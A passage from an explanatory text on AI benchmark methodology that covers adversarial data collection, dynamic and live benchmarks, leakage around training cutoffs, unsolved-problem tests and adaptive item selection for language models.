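2. The model responds, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each answer. If it is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it is wrong, the worker suggests a reason.
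3. Two other workers check each statement that fooled the model, and a third settles any disagreement. The writer earns a bonus if the statement passes.
4. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test set, train a stronger model on the other statements, and start again with new passages.

The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018, and the next two used versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model. The model made confirmed errors on 18% of the workers' statements in the first round and 8% in the second. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

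In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, since people who chant a name think they know it, but the model answered that the passage did not settle whether this was true. The worker had to think of only this one example, while a programmer would have had to foresee this kind of inference to build it into a generator.

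*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website. Its first four tasks were inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. On the last three, between 34% and 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors.

Adversarial collection also avoids spending money on items that every model gets right. Bowman and Dahl (2021) oppose the method in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, but they explain why ordinary items become expensive when models are already accurate. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many ordinary items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial items cost more apiece, but a test may need far fewer of them.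 Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 per item, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets.

### Different without being better

The table gives some of Nie and colleagues' results, in per cent. All the models had first trained on ordinary inference data. The last column shows results on MNLI, an ordinary test.

| Model | Extra training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
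| BERT | none | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT | round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT | rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT | rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa | none | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test consists entirely of its own errors, so the score doesn't measure how well it understands English. Random guessing would score 33% on any of the three rounds, which is higher than RoBERTa's 22% on the third. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often a model would fail on passages and statements in general.

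Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can do well on such a test by making different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer. For example, a company's accounting model might get 90% of the work right and fail only on refunds, so workers who try to fool it will collect refund problems. A second model that handles refunds but fails on percentages, which make up 20% of the work, will get every collected problem right. It will rank above the first model even though it makes twice as many errors on the company's work.

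The collected items also leave out whatever the first model already does well. If that model never makes a mistake in addition, no one earns a bonus for an addition problem, so the test won't contain any. A later model could then lose the ability to add, and its score wouldn't drop.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how the model that workers were trying to fool scores on the resulting test. In the table, RoBERTa beats BERT on MNLI and on the round that workers wrote against BERT, but falls behind on the two rounds they wrote against RoBERTa. The 3.5-point gap in round 2 could be sampling error, but the 6.7-point gap in round 3, on 1,200 items, is much less likely to be.

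Phang and colleagues found similar signs in Adversarial NLI and in a question-answering set, though they thought two datasets were too few for strong conclusions. They had more evidence on automatic filtering, a related method in which a program removes items that are easy for a given model. They tried 18 models as the filter on four datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended heavily on which model did the filtering. Some of this variation is noise, because a few items can change the ranking when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

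Kiela and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They recommend also testing models on every earlier round and on ordinary test sets, which would catch the model that forgot how to add. They also suggest having workers try to fool several kinds of model at once so that no single one is at a disadvantage, though they admit this can't include models that don't exist yet.

Bowman and Dahl see more promise in adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. If the same people needed five minutes per error for one system and twenty for another, the comparison wouldn't depend on items chosen for their effect on only one of them. Kiela and colleagues similarly propose measuring a model by its error rate during collection. However, this rate also depends on the people and the material. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, it rose slightly,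 to 8.6%, after the researchers added news, fiction and other sources, but it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone.

### What practice on the collected items teaches

Once researchers publish the collected items, developers can train on them. In the table, BERT's score on each round rises most when it trains on that round's data. Training on round 1 raised its score by 44 points on that round but by only half a point on round 3. The 44 points overstate the effect, because BERT started at zero on round 1 and almost any change to it would have raised that score. Still, round 3 evidently contained difficulties that training on round 1 did little to remove. The workers may have found new weaknesses, but the passages and the model they were trying to fool had also changed.

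Some of the gain came from learning the writers' habits. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the test set, so no model trained on anything they had written. Before training on the new data, BERT scored about 20% both on these workers' items and on the whole test. After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on their items and 50.5% overall. Because a model can learn a writer's habits, the number of writers limits the conclusions a score can support, much as the number of templates did for generated problems.

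Two later studies compared the method with ordinary collection by how well the items from each work as training data. The results are indirect evidence about the coverage gap, because if people who try to fool a model write about a wider range of difficulties, a model trained on their items should do better on a test written by someone else.

In 2021, Kaushik and three colleagues ran a large randomized study of question answering with one round of adversarial data collection. According to *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), training on the adversarial questions improved accuracy on other adversarial tests but not on ordinary ones. One round may have been too few, so Wallace and colleagues ran twenty rounds.

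### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs so that they could afford so many rounds. The paragraphs came from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the physicist Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or didn't. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 in all, of which about 7,000 passed the checks.

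For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without a model to fool. They removed 21 that too many people got wrong. People answered 93.2% of the rest correctly.

For the first four rounds, the statements that workers wrote without a model were the best training data. After that, the adversarial statements were better, and those written against the retrained model were the best. After 20 rounds, a model trained on those statements scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on the statements written without a model, which implies that the second model scored about 79%.

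In the last round, a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a worker facing the retrained model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which the reader has to work out from the family history. On average, the second group's sentences were longer, more complex and less alike, and used a wider range of words. Adversarial collection increased variety here, at least when the model kept changing, although Bowman and Dahl had warned that it tends to reduce it.

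The benefit was smaller for a model that the workers hadn't been trying to fool. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, another language model, on each group's statements. It scored 83.1% with the ordinary statements and 85.8% with those from the retrained-model group. That is 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for the model the workers were trying to fool. The adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each, though Wallace and colleagues judged a few of them better value than many ordinary ones.

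Training on any of the three sets of statements made no noticeable difference to the model's performance on two existing inference tests that used other passages. The workers had found more of the difficulties in these ten paragraphs, but learning from them didn't make the model better at reading other texts. Wallace and colleagues hoped that running the same process on thousands of paragraphs might give a different result, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

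### How far the loop can go in theory

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much such a loop could achieve if everyone did their job well. Let D be the target distribution, meaning all the items that matter, each with its proper weight. In round t there is a distribution of items Dₜ and a classifier hₜ, which is a model that assigns an answer to each item. The loop starts from D₀ and repeats three steps:

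1. Developers train hₜ until its error rate on Dₜ is at most e.
2. Annotators find all the items in D that hₜ gets wrong, in their true proportions.
3. The next distribution mixes D₀ with the errors of every classifier so far, in equal parts.

At the end, the classifiers vote on each item. If developers could reach e = 0, three rounds would be enough, because each new classifier would be right on every item that an earlier one got wrong. No two would be wrong about the same item, so the majority would always be right.

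With e above zero, the classifiers can share some errors. Take the simplest case, where D₀ is the same as D. Let Eₜ be the set of items that hₜ gets wrong, and let P be the probability under D. The first classifier has P(E₀) ≤ e. Half of the second one's training distribution consists of the first one's errors, so

½P(E₁) + ½P(E₁ | E₀) ≤ e.

The second classifier therefore fails on at most a share 2e of the first one's errors, and the two share errors on at most e × 2e = 2e² of all items. The third trains on three equal parts and can fail on at most 3e of any part. It shares at most e × 3e = 3e² with the first and 2e × 3e = 6e² with the second. The vote is wrong only if at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most

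2e² + 3e² + 6e² = 11e².

With e = 0.1, e² is 0.01, so leaving constants aside, the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. With the constant included, the bound is 11e², or 11%, which is no better than a single classifier. This bound is too pessimistic because it lets a classifier make all its allowed errors in several places at once. In the worst case under a stricter count, the second classifier fails on a fraction 2e of the original items and on none of the first one's errors, and the third fails on a fraction 3e of the second one's errors. The combined error rate is then 6e², or 6%.

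Further rounds don't guarantee an improvement beyond the order of e². Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the vote's error rate never falls below e²/8, however many rounds there are. For example, with e = 0.1, there could be 800 equally common items and 20 classifiers that each get 20 of them wrong. One item fools all 20 classifiers, and each classifier's other 19 errors are unique to it. Annotators report the shared item every time, but it makes up only 5% of any classifier's errors, so the next classifier can get it wrong again and stay within its 10% allowance. After 20 rounds, developers can start reusing the old classifiers, because each one's errors now make up such a small part of the mix. The vote never gets the shared item right, which leaves an error rate of 1/800, or e²/8.

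This is a worst case, and later rounds may still help. For e = 0.1, the guarantee is 6% and the floor is 0.125%, which leaves much room for improvement. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the loop with small classifiers for images and for inference, using a program instead of annotators. Over 20 or more rounds, the vote's error rate levelled off above zero, even though they had chosen the items so that a perfect classifier existed.

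A two-level design has a better guarantee when e is small. Annotators look for errors in the combined vote of the first three classifiers. These errors go into the training mix for a second group of three, and both groups' errors go into the mix for a third. The three groups then vote. Each group is wrong on about e² of all items, but a later group is wrong on about e of an earlier group's errors, so two groups are wrong together on about e² × e = e³ of all items. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1% for e = 0.1. But the constant in the proof is 543, so this bound improves on 11e² only when e is below about 2%. The design also requires training nine classifiers one after another.

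### Items without a right answer

The theory so far assumes that every item has a correct label. Shirali and colleagues also considered what happens when some labels are random, for example because annotators disagree. No classifier can reliably predict these labels, so the items keep appearing among classifiers' errors.

Suppose 20 of every 100 items have random labels. A classifier will get about 10 of them wrong by chance. If it also gets 10 of the other 80 wrong, half of its errors are on items with no right answer. When the next round mixes these errors equally with the original items, the share of randomly labeled items rises from 20% to 35%. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels is greater than e, these items can remain a substantial part of the benchmark for many rounds. The number of rounds grows with the ratio of that share to e.

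The 20% figure may be plausible. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the items in several inference datasets. Their own example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some people, including regulators, have said yes. Ambiguous items do less harm than random labels because people may still favour one answer, so the calculation probably overstates the effect.

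Having other people check the statements removes many of these items. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of statements, and the checkers confirmed 62% of these apparent errors. In the second round, against a stronger model, they confirmed only 49%. This fits the theory, since a better model makes fewer clear errors while the disputable statements remain. But the writers may also have made more mistakes as the task got harder.

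### What the annotators can reach

The theory assumes that annotators can find every error the model makes on a fixed target distribution, but in practice they may not cover all of it. If no annotator writes a certain kind of item, the model's errors on that kind are never found, and the theory's guarantees don't apply to it. For example, annotators who are told to write only sums of two positive whole numbers will never discover that a model mishandles negative amounts, such as refunds.

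Real annotators work under many such restrictions. In the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, every passage came from Wikipedia and was 250 to 600 characters long. The question-answering task on Dynabench required each answer to be a continuous stretch of the passage, so workers couldn't ask yes-or-no questions or questions that the passage didn't answer. Kiela and colleagues planned to relax these rules, but that was also the designers' decision.

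Pay and time affect what people look for within the rules. Workers on Adversarial NLI were done with a passage as soon as the model made a mistake, so they had no reason to look for a second or deeper weakness. They could also reuse a trick that worked. To make this harder, Nie and colleagues switched at random between several versions of the model in the later rounds.

What people think to write depends partly on what the researchers show them, even though they can in principle write anything. In Dynabench's sentiment task, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review. The edited sentences were more linguistically diverse.

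People who try to fool a model can find more of its failures with training and persistence. For hate speech, the Dynabench team hired and trained analysts instead of using casual workers, and retrained the model after each of four rounds. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. At least on this task, the analysts' work helped the model handle examples they had not written.

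Kiela and colleagues describe a question-answering study in which workers needed more time for each valid question as the model improved, while other people got fewer of those questions right. The method needs questions that the model gets wrong and people get right, and these become scarcer as models improve. BERT and RoBERTa are far weaker than 2026 systems, so the error rates in these studies are a poor guide to how often workers could fool a current model. Kiela and colleagues expected that experts would have to replace casual workers, but experts can only contribute errors they recognize, and other people have to be able to check them.

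## Do tests built from new events and new problems escape?

Chollet, who objected that a fixed program limits the variety of its tasks, also suggested a remedy. Whatever produces the tasks should draw on an outside source, such as the real world, whose complexity no short program contains. He thought this would make a test truly open-ended. In the notation used earlier, an item x that a generator G builds from a seed s and outside material d satisfies

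K(x) ≤ |G| + |s| + |d| + c.

New material can therefore keep adding information even if the generator never changes. A longer random seed would also raise this limit, as it did for the sum with a million digits, but without adding new rules. The real world can also supply new rules, for example through a puzzle that needs an unfamiliar trick or a software bug that nobody foresaw. Whether those rules reach the test depends on how testers turn the material into items.

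### New material and new tasks

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, built a test of about 1,000 questions, divided into 18 tasks in six categories. Most of the tasks use recent material:

| Recent material | What the model has to do | What is new each time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions | solve a reworded problem, or put missing equations back into a solution | the problem |
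| Programming contests | write or complete a program | the problem |
| Research abstracts | correct misspellings that a program inserted | the text |
| Film synopses | put shuffled sentences back in order | the text |
| Newspaper articles | summarize or rewrite them under rules such as a word limit | the text |
| Public data tables | reformat a table, or match or name its columns | the table |

In the first two rows, someone outside the project has invented a new problem. In the others, the testers designed the exercise once, and the recent material serves much the same purpose as a seed. An exercise that uses abstracts would still test only proofreading, even with a million new ones. The three reasoning tasks use no recent material. They are a harder version of a puzzle from an older benchmark, logic puzzles from a generator, and 50 handwritten questions about shapes.

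*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes all its problems, along with their dates, from three programming-contest websites. It runs a model's program on a set of test inputs and counts the problem as solved if every output is correct.

Live software benchmarks also draw tasks from issues, the bug reports and requests that programmers post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets an issue and the project's code and has to write a fix, which automatic tests check. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated way to collect such tasks. Its team runs every model with the same simple tools and instructions, and flags any result that includes issues older than the model's release.

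Forecasting benchmarks come closest to escaping the finite-test-set problem, because the answers don't exist yet when the model responds. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automatically generates and regularly updates a set of 1,000 questions about future events. A model gives a probability for each, and the testers wait for the outcome.

### What happens at the training cutoff

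Dated problems let testers compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Jain and colleagues' most dramatic result came from a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters, which solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode but almost none of those from September. They had only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so the May score could easily be off by 20 points, but chance can't explain a fall to almost zero. Another model, Codestral, fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. With about 40 problems a month from the study's three sites combined, that drop is close to what chance could produce.

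Leakage is the best explanation for DeepSeek's collapse, and DeepSeek's own researchers acknowledged the possibility. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended before any of these problems appeared, so its score should also have dropped if LeetCode had suddenly become much harder. Its score showed no drastic change from month to month. Scores on AtCoder, another of the sites, were also fairly stable.

A drop after the cutoff proves little without a comparison like this. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have leaked. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Four of the five models still did better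 on the older half of the questions, relative to human forecasters, by as much as 0.061. A model has the most information about the period just before its cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from this effect, however many questions a tester uses. They propose two ways to separate them:

- Look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff. This assumes that honest performance changes gradually, while memorized answers stop at once.
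- Compare the model with another that can't have seen the answers. This assumes that the age of a question affects both models' honest performance equally.

The comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-4 Turbo is an informal version of the second method. Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to five models that had seemed to show leakage and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

Their calculations also show why it helps to ask for forecasts before the event. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give a 60% chance to something that then happens, for an error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If traces of later news move its forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

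New problems can also show that developers have trained a model too narrowly for an old test. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a fixed set of programming problems, but 26.3% on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. Many other models scored about the same on both, so the new problems can't simply have been harder for every model. However, even with a supply of new contest problems, developers can still train models on old ones. Jain and colleagues note that the training data for the StarCoder2 models included competition problems.

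### Keeping a live benchmark live

A live benchmark prevents leakage only while someone keeps adding new problems. systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* article reports that, as of July 2026, the latest release contained 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. NVIDIA's documentation gives the same count and dates for that release. A model whose training data extends beyond April 2025 may have seen any of these problems, so for that model LiveCodeBench is now a fixed test set.

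Other live benchmarks have continued to grow. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence for claims of record performance, analysed LiveBench results for 58 models on 21 sets of questions in seven categories. ForecastBench still provided usable questions for Zhang and Stadie's 2026 study. SWE-bench-Live (2025) began with 1,319 software tasks from 93 projects and soon grew to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects. Its developers planned monthly updates, but the latest one in its website's news section is from June 2025. They may have added tasks since without announcing them there.

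Even with regular updates, suitable new items appear slowly. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) says that the pace of software development, the availability of projects and the cost of checking tasks all limit the supply. Testers therefore have to trade off avoiding leakage against reducing sampling error. LiveCodeBench gained about 44 problems a month over its first two years, so a tester who uses only the three months since a model's cutoff has about 130 problems. For a model that scores 80%, that gives a margin of error of about seven points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 1,000 problems, or nearly two years of contests, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

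Another problem with forecasting is that the answers arrive late. A question about the next ten years can't help anyone choose a model this year, so a benchmark that has to produce results quickly must favour near-term events.

### What gets through the filter

The live software tests imitate SWE-bench, a benchmark whose designers discarded most of their candidate tasks. According to *AIOS* (2024), a paper about a system for running AI agents, they started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change only if it resolved an issue and added tests, the software installed successfully, and at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, or about one in 39 of the proposed changes.

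This stage excludes other work that programmers do, such as improving documentation, reorganizing code without changing what it does, and deciding that a requested feature would be a mistake. Such work does not have to produce a test that fails before the change and passes after it. The 90,000 changes were already a narrow selection, since they came from 12 public projects in one language. SWE-bench-Live covers 164 projects, but its tasks still consist of resolving issues, with automatic tests to check the result.

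The filter can also remove the most important part of an event that has entered the benchmark. In LiveBench's newspaper tasks, the model reads a recent article from *The Guardian* and might have to summarize it in a certain number of words. White and colleagues score only whether it followed instructions like the word count, so a summary that names the wrong winner of an election could get full marks. They chose this scoring because it doesn't depend on another model's judgement, and they acknowledge that it rules out requests such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii. Their questions were also all in English.

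Jain and colleagues left out contest problems that contained pictures or accepted several correct answers. They also excluded the hardest contests, because the models of 2024 could solve almost none of those problems. Excluding them helped to distinguish the models of the time, but new problems below the same difficulty limit would now do little to distinguish strong models, however recent the problems were. The testers would have to raise the limit.

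Forecasting benchmarks need questions with clear answers that someone will eventually publish. Karger and colleagues take many of ForecastBench's questions from prediction websites, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench also includes questions about chess players' ratings, and that a rival series by the prediction site Metaculus has included questions about podcast rankings. Such questions are easy to settle, but doing well on them may have little to do with the ability to forecast a war.

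ForecastBench also combines questions by asking whether two events will both happen. 100 events make 4,950 pairs, but the answers still depend on only 100 outcomes. If one unexpected election result settles a dozen of the original questions, the test has even fewer independent items.

In all these cases, people have fixed the sources, the format and the scoring, so the relocation objection is correct on that point. But the tests can still include items that those people didn't anticipate, provided their filter accepts them, whereas CoinRun's designers would have had to move the coin themselves.

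### A better model or an easier month?

When the questions change, scores from different months are hard to compare. Apart from chance, the change in score is

gain in ability − rise in difficulty.

Suppose an older model scored 60% in January and a newer one scores 65% in June. The newer model may be better, or the June questions may be easier.

White and colleagues deliberately make this problem worse by replacing the easiest tasks as well as the oldest. After two updates, average scores had fallen by about 1.2%, although the models hadn't changed. They also report that model rankings stayed almost identical, with a correlation above 0.997 between successive versions. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because most of the questions were the same each time. The first update added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. Comparing models'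 scores on only the new questions with their scores on the old ones would be more informative.

The simplest remedy is to test the older model again on the June questions. If it scores 52%, they were eight points harder for it, and the newer model is 13 points ahead. White and colleagues do this each month for the best or most popular 40 to 50 models, using about 200 questions per model. The method works only if the older model is still available and unchanged. It also assumes that the June questions are equally fair to both models, which may be nearly true for contest mathematics. In forecasting, however, the older model's knowledge is more out of date, and some of its eight-point drop could come from that. This would be a real disadvantage in use, but it would not mean that the questions were harder.

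Testers can also keep some questions in both versions. Suppose the older model scored 60% on these shared questions in January, and the newer model scores 65% on them in June but 55% on the new questions. The testers can conclude that the newer model is five points better and that the new questions are ten points harder.

This works only if the shared questions haven't leaked. If leakage raises the newer model's score on them to 75%, the model will seem 15 points better, and the new questions will seem 20 points harder. The shared questions are also the oldest in the test, so they are the most likely to have leaked. White and colleagues keep each month's new questions private for a month, but those questions can't serve as secret shared questions after that.

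Statistical linking estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty on a common scale, from all the results together. It can compare two models that never answered the same questions, as long as other models or questions connect them. The usual methods assume that a question that is hard for one model is also hard for the others, but this can fail. On LiveBench, OpenAI's o1-preview scored six points higher overall than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 16 points lower on programming. A new version with more programming would be harder for o1-preview and easier for Claude, so no single adjustment for difficulty could be right for both.

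In forecasting, the human crowd is another possible reference point. Zhang and Stadie compare each model's error with the crowd's error on the same question, which adjusts for months that were hard to predict. But a model could then appear to improve because the crowd got worse, or because the questions moved to subjects the crowd knew less about.

These adjustments are unnecessary if the tester only wants to know which current model is best on the current questions. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so all the models tested on it answer the same questions. The difficulty arises when people use a live benchmark to measure progress over several years.

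### Problems nobody has solved

An answer that nobody knows can't be in the training data, so Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems collects unsolved research problems for which a program can check a proposed answer. Another source of unsolved problems is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them still open.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing solutions in published papers. His site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it tested the model's ability to search rather than to make mathematical discoveries.

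Automatic checking also favours certain kinds of problem. Until 2019, for example, nobody knew three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 42. A program could have checked any proposed answer instantly. A proof that no such numbers exist would have been much harder to check, unless the author wrote it in a formal language that a computer can verify. A program can't score a new theory for its depth or usefulness.

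Few unsolved problems are suitable, and people choose them because they are interesting and might be solvable. If a system solves none of 20 problems, its true success rate on problems of that kind could still be as high as 14%, even if the 20 were a random sample. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, either. It may need one clever idea or a century of work, so a failure gives little information about how close the system came.

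Each problem also counts as unsolved only until someone solves it. Once the solution is public, it can enter the training data of later systems. If testers remove the solved problems, later systems face only the problems that earlier systems couldn't solve. To compare two systems fairly, testers would have to give both the same problems before publishing any solutions, with the same computing time and human help.

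A single success can still be strong evidence that a system can produce new mathematics, if experts have searched for earlier solutions and checked the result. To estimate how often the system succeeds, they would also need to know how many problems it tried.

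## Does choosing items to suit the test-taker widen the test?

Live benchmarks need a steady supply of new questions. Adaptive selection is meant to get more information from existing questions by giving each test-taker only those that suit its level. Examinations for people have used it since the 1970s, and current examples include the GMAT business school admission test and the licensing examination for American nurses.

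### How an adaptive examination works

The examiner needs a stock of items of known difficulty. The test usually begins with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability and picks the item that should improve that estimate most. The test ends when the estimate is precise enough or the test-taker reaches a maximum number of items.

Since strong test-takers get harder items, the number of correct answers can't serve as the score. *Item response theory* gets round this by placing test-takers and items on one scale, as statistical linking does for live benchmarks. In its two-parameter version, a test-taker of ability t answers an item correctly with probability

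P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When t equals b, the chance is 50%. The information that the item carries about t is

a²P(1 − P),

which is greatest when P is one half. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

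When a = 1.5, an item that matches the test-taker provides 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units of information. If the item is three units too easy, P is 0.989 and the information is 0.024, about 1/23 as much. A tester would need 45 matched items, or more than a thousand of the easy ones, to bring the standard error down to 0.2.

The estimate moves quickly at first. Suppose the program starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A correct answer to an item of difficulty 0 raises the estimate to about 0.5. If the test-taker then misses an item of difficulty 0.5, the estimate falls to about 0.1.

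The values of a and b come from *calibration*. Before the adaptive test exists, many other test-takers answer the items, and a program finds the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. The adaptive test therefore depends on how those earlier test-takers answered.

### What it saves on language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six well-known benchmarks on the results of 102 language models. They tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training. To judge validity, they compared a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that is supposed to measure the same ability. They also measured how much scores varied between successive points. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

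| Items per benchmark | Score | Distance between ranks | Jumpiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | share correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| 50 at random | estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| 50 chosen adaptively | estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| All | share correct | 9.1 | 23.8 |

Replacing the share of correct answers with an ability estimate produced most of the gain in validity, and adaptive selection produced most of the gain in stability. On MMLU, the method beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items.

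The last figure in the table is odd, because a full benchmark should be steadier than a sample from it, yet 500 random items had a jumpiness of only 10.2. The measure divides the ups and downs by a model's overall gain, so a few models that barely improved may dominate the average. The advantage of adaptive selection over random items is better supported, because it appeared on all six benchmarks. The validity measure is also narrow, since it shows only that one set of short questions predicts ranks on another set, not that it predicts performance at work.

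Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used more than 3,000 models for calibration and stopped each test once the estimate was precise enough. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, they needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 available items. The ability estimates were off by 0.157 on average, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. When they converted ability back into a percentage score on all 5,600 items, the average error was 2.0 points.

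However, 100 random items gave an error of 2.4 points, so adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed much less when compared with a simple random sample than with the full benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 48 adaptive items gave an error of 2.3 points, slightly worse than the 2.1 points from 100 random items.

A fixed selection of items can also make a test much shorter. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems with the same 265 for every model, and scores changed by an average of 0.8 points. Existing benchmarks evidently contain many items that give testers much the same information about existing models.

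### The same stock in a better order

Adaptive selection reduces sampling error, or the work needed to reduce it, but it doesn't narrow the coverage gap because it can only choose from the existing items. If the company's accounting items include none about refunds, a refund question will never appear, whatever the ability estimate. The stopping rule doesn't help either, because it depends on how precisely the test has estimated t, not on which tasks the test has left out.

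The stock of items also has an upper limit on difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no model solved during calibration all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, and the scale doesn't show which of them are harder. If the model answers everything correctly, the best-fitting ability is infinite, and only the starting assumption that abilities follow a bell curve keeps the estimate finite. The remedy is to recalibrate regularly with newer models and, eventually, to write harder items.

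Adaptive selection gives some protection against leakage, because each test reveals few of the items in the stock. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the tests for two models typically shared between 11% and 23% of their items. But the stock came from public benchmarks, so developers could have trained on all of it beforehand.

Selection can even narrow the test that a particular system takes. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptively chosen items may no longer represent the full benchmark. A tester can correct for this by using the formula to predict how the system would answer the items it never saw, but the correction is only as good as those predictions.

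### A model that fails easy questions

Adaptive selection, like statistical linking, relies on items having the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, and it uses that order to skip questions. Anyone who usually solves the hard items should almost always solve the easy ones, so including the easy ones would waste time.

Suppose half of the company's stock consists of simple sums of difficulty −1, and the rest ranges from medium problems at 0 to very hard ones at 4. A new system performs on the second half like a test-taker of ability 2, but gets 30% of the simple sums wrong. The test starts with a medium problem, which the system has a 95% chance of solving, and then moves to harder ones. At ability 2, a simple sum gives about 1/23 as much information as a problem of difficulty 2, so the testing program will probably never select one. The formula predicts a success rate of 98.9% on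 the simple sums, but the real rate is 70%, so the predicted score for the whole stock is about 14 points too high. A random sample of 100 items would have included about 50 simple sums, and the system would have failed about 15 of them.

During calibration, Li and colleagues discarded every item that more than 95% of models answered correctly, along with items on which success had little connection with a model's total score. Both rules make sense for comparing the models in the calibration data, but they may have removed items that would reveal a later model's failures.

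Low discrimination often means the answer key is wrong, since strong models then lose marks for correct answers. Hofmann and colleagues found that adaptive tests of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled items, compared with 0.75 in random tests. Avoiding mislabeled items is a benefit, but the selection rule would also avoid correctly labeled questions that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right, because they produce the same pattern.

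The score might not show the problem even if the system answered every question. If all the items have the same discrimination, the two-parameter estimate depends only on how many the system got right, so a system that misses ten easy items gets the same ability estimate as one that misses ten hard items.

Li and colleagues use a formula that also allows for guessing and can separate such cases. Two of their models each scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but received ability scores of 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on hard items and the second on easy ones. The researchers count this as an advantage over plain accuracy. But for a company whose accounts are mostly simple sums, the model with the lower ability score could be the better choice.

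### Is there one order of difficulty?

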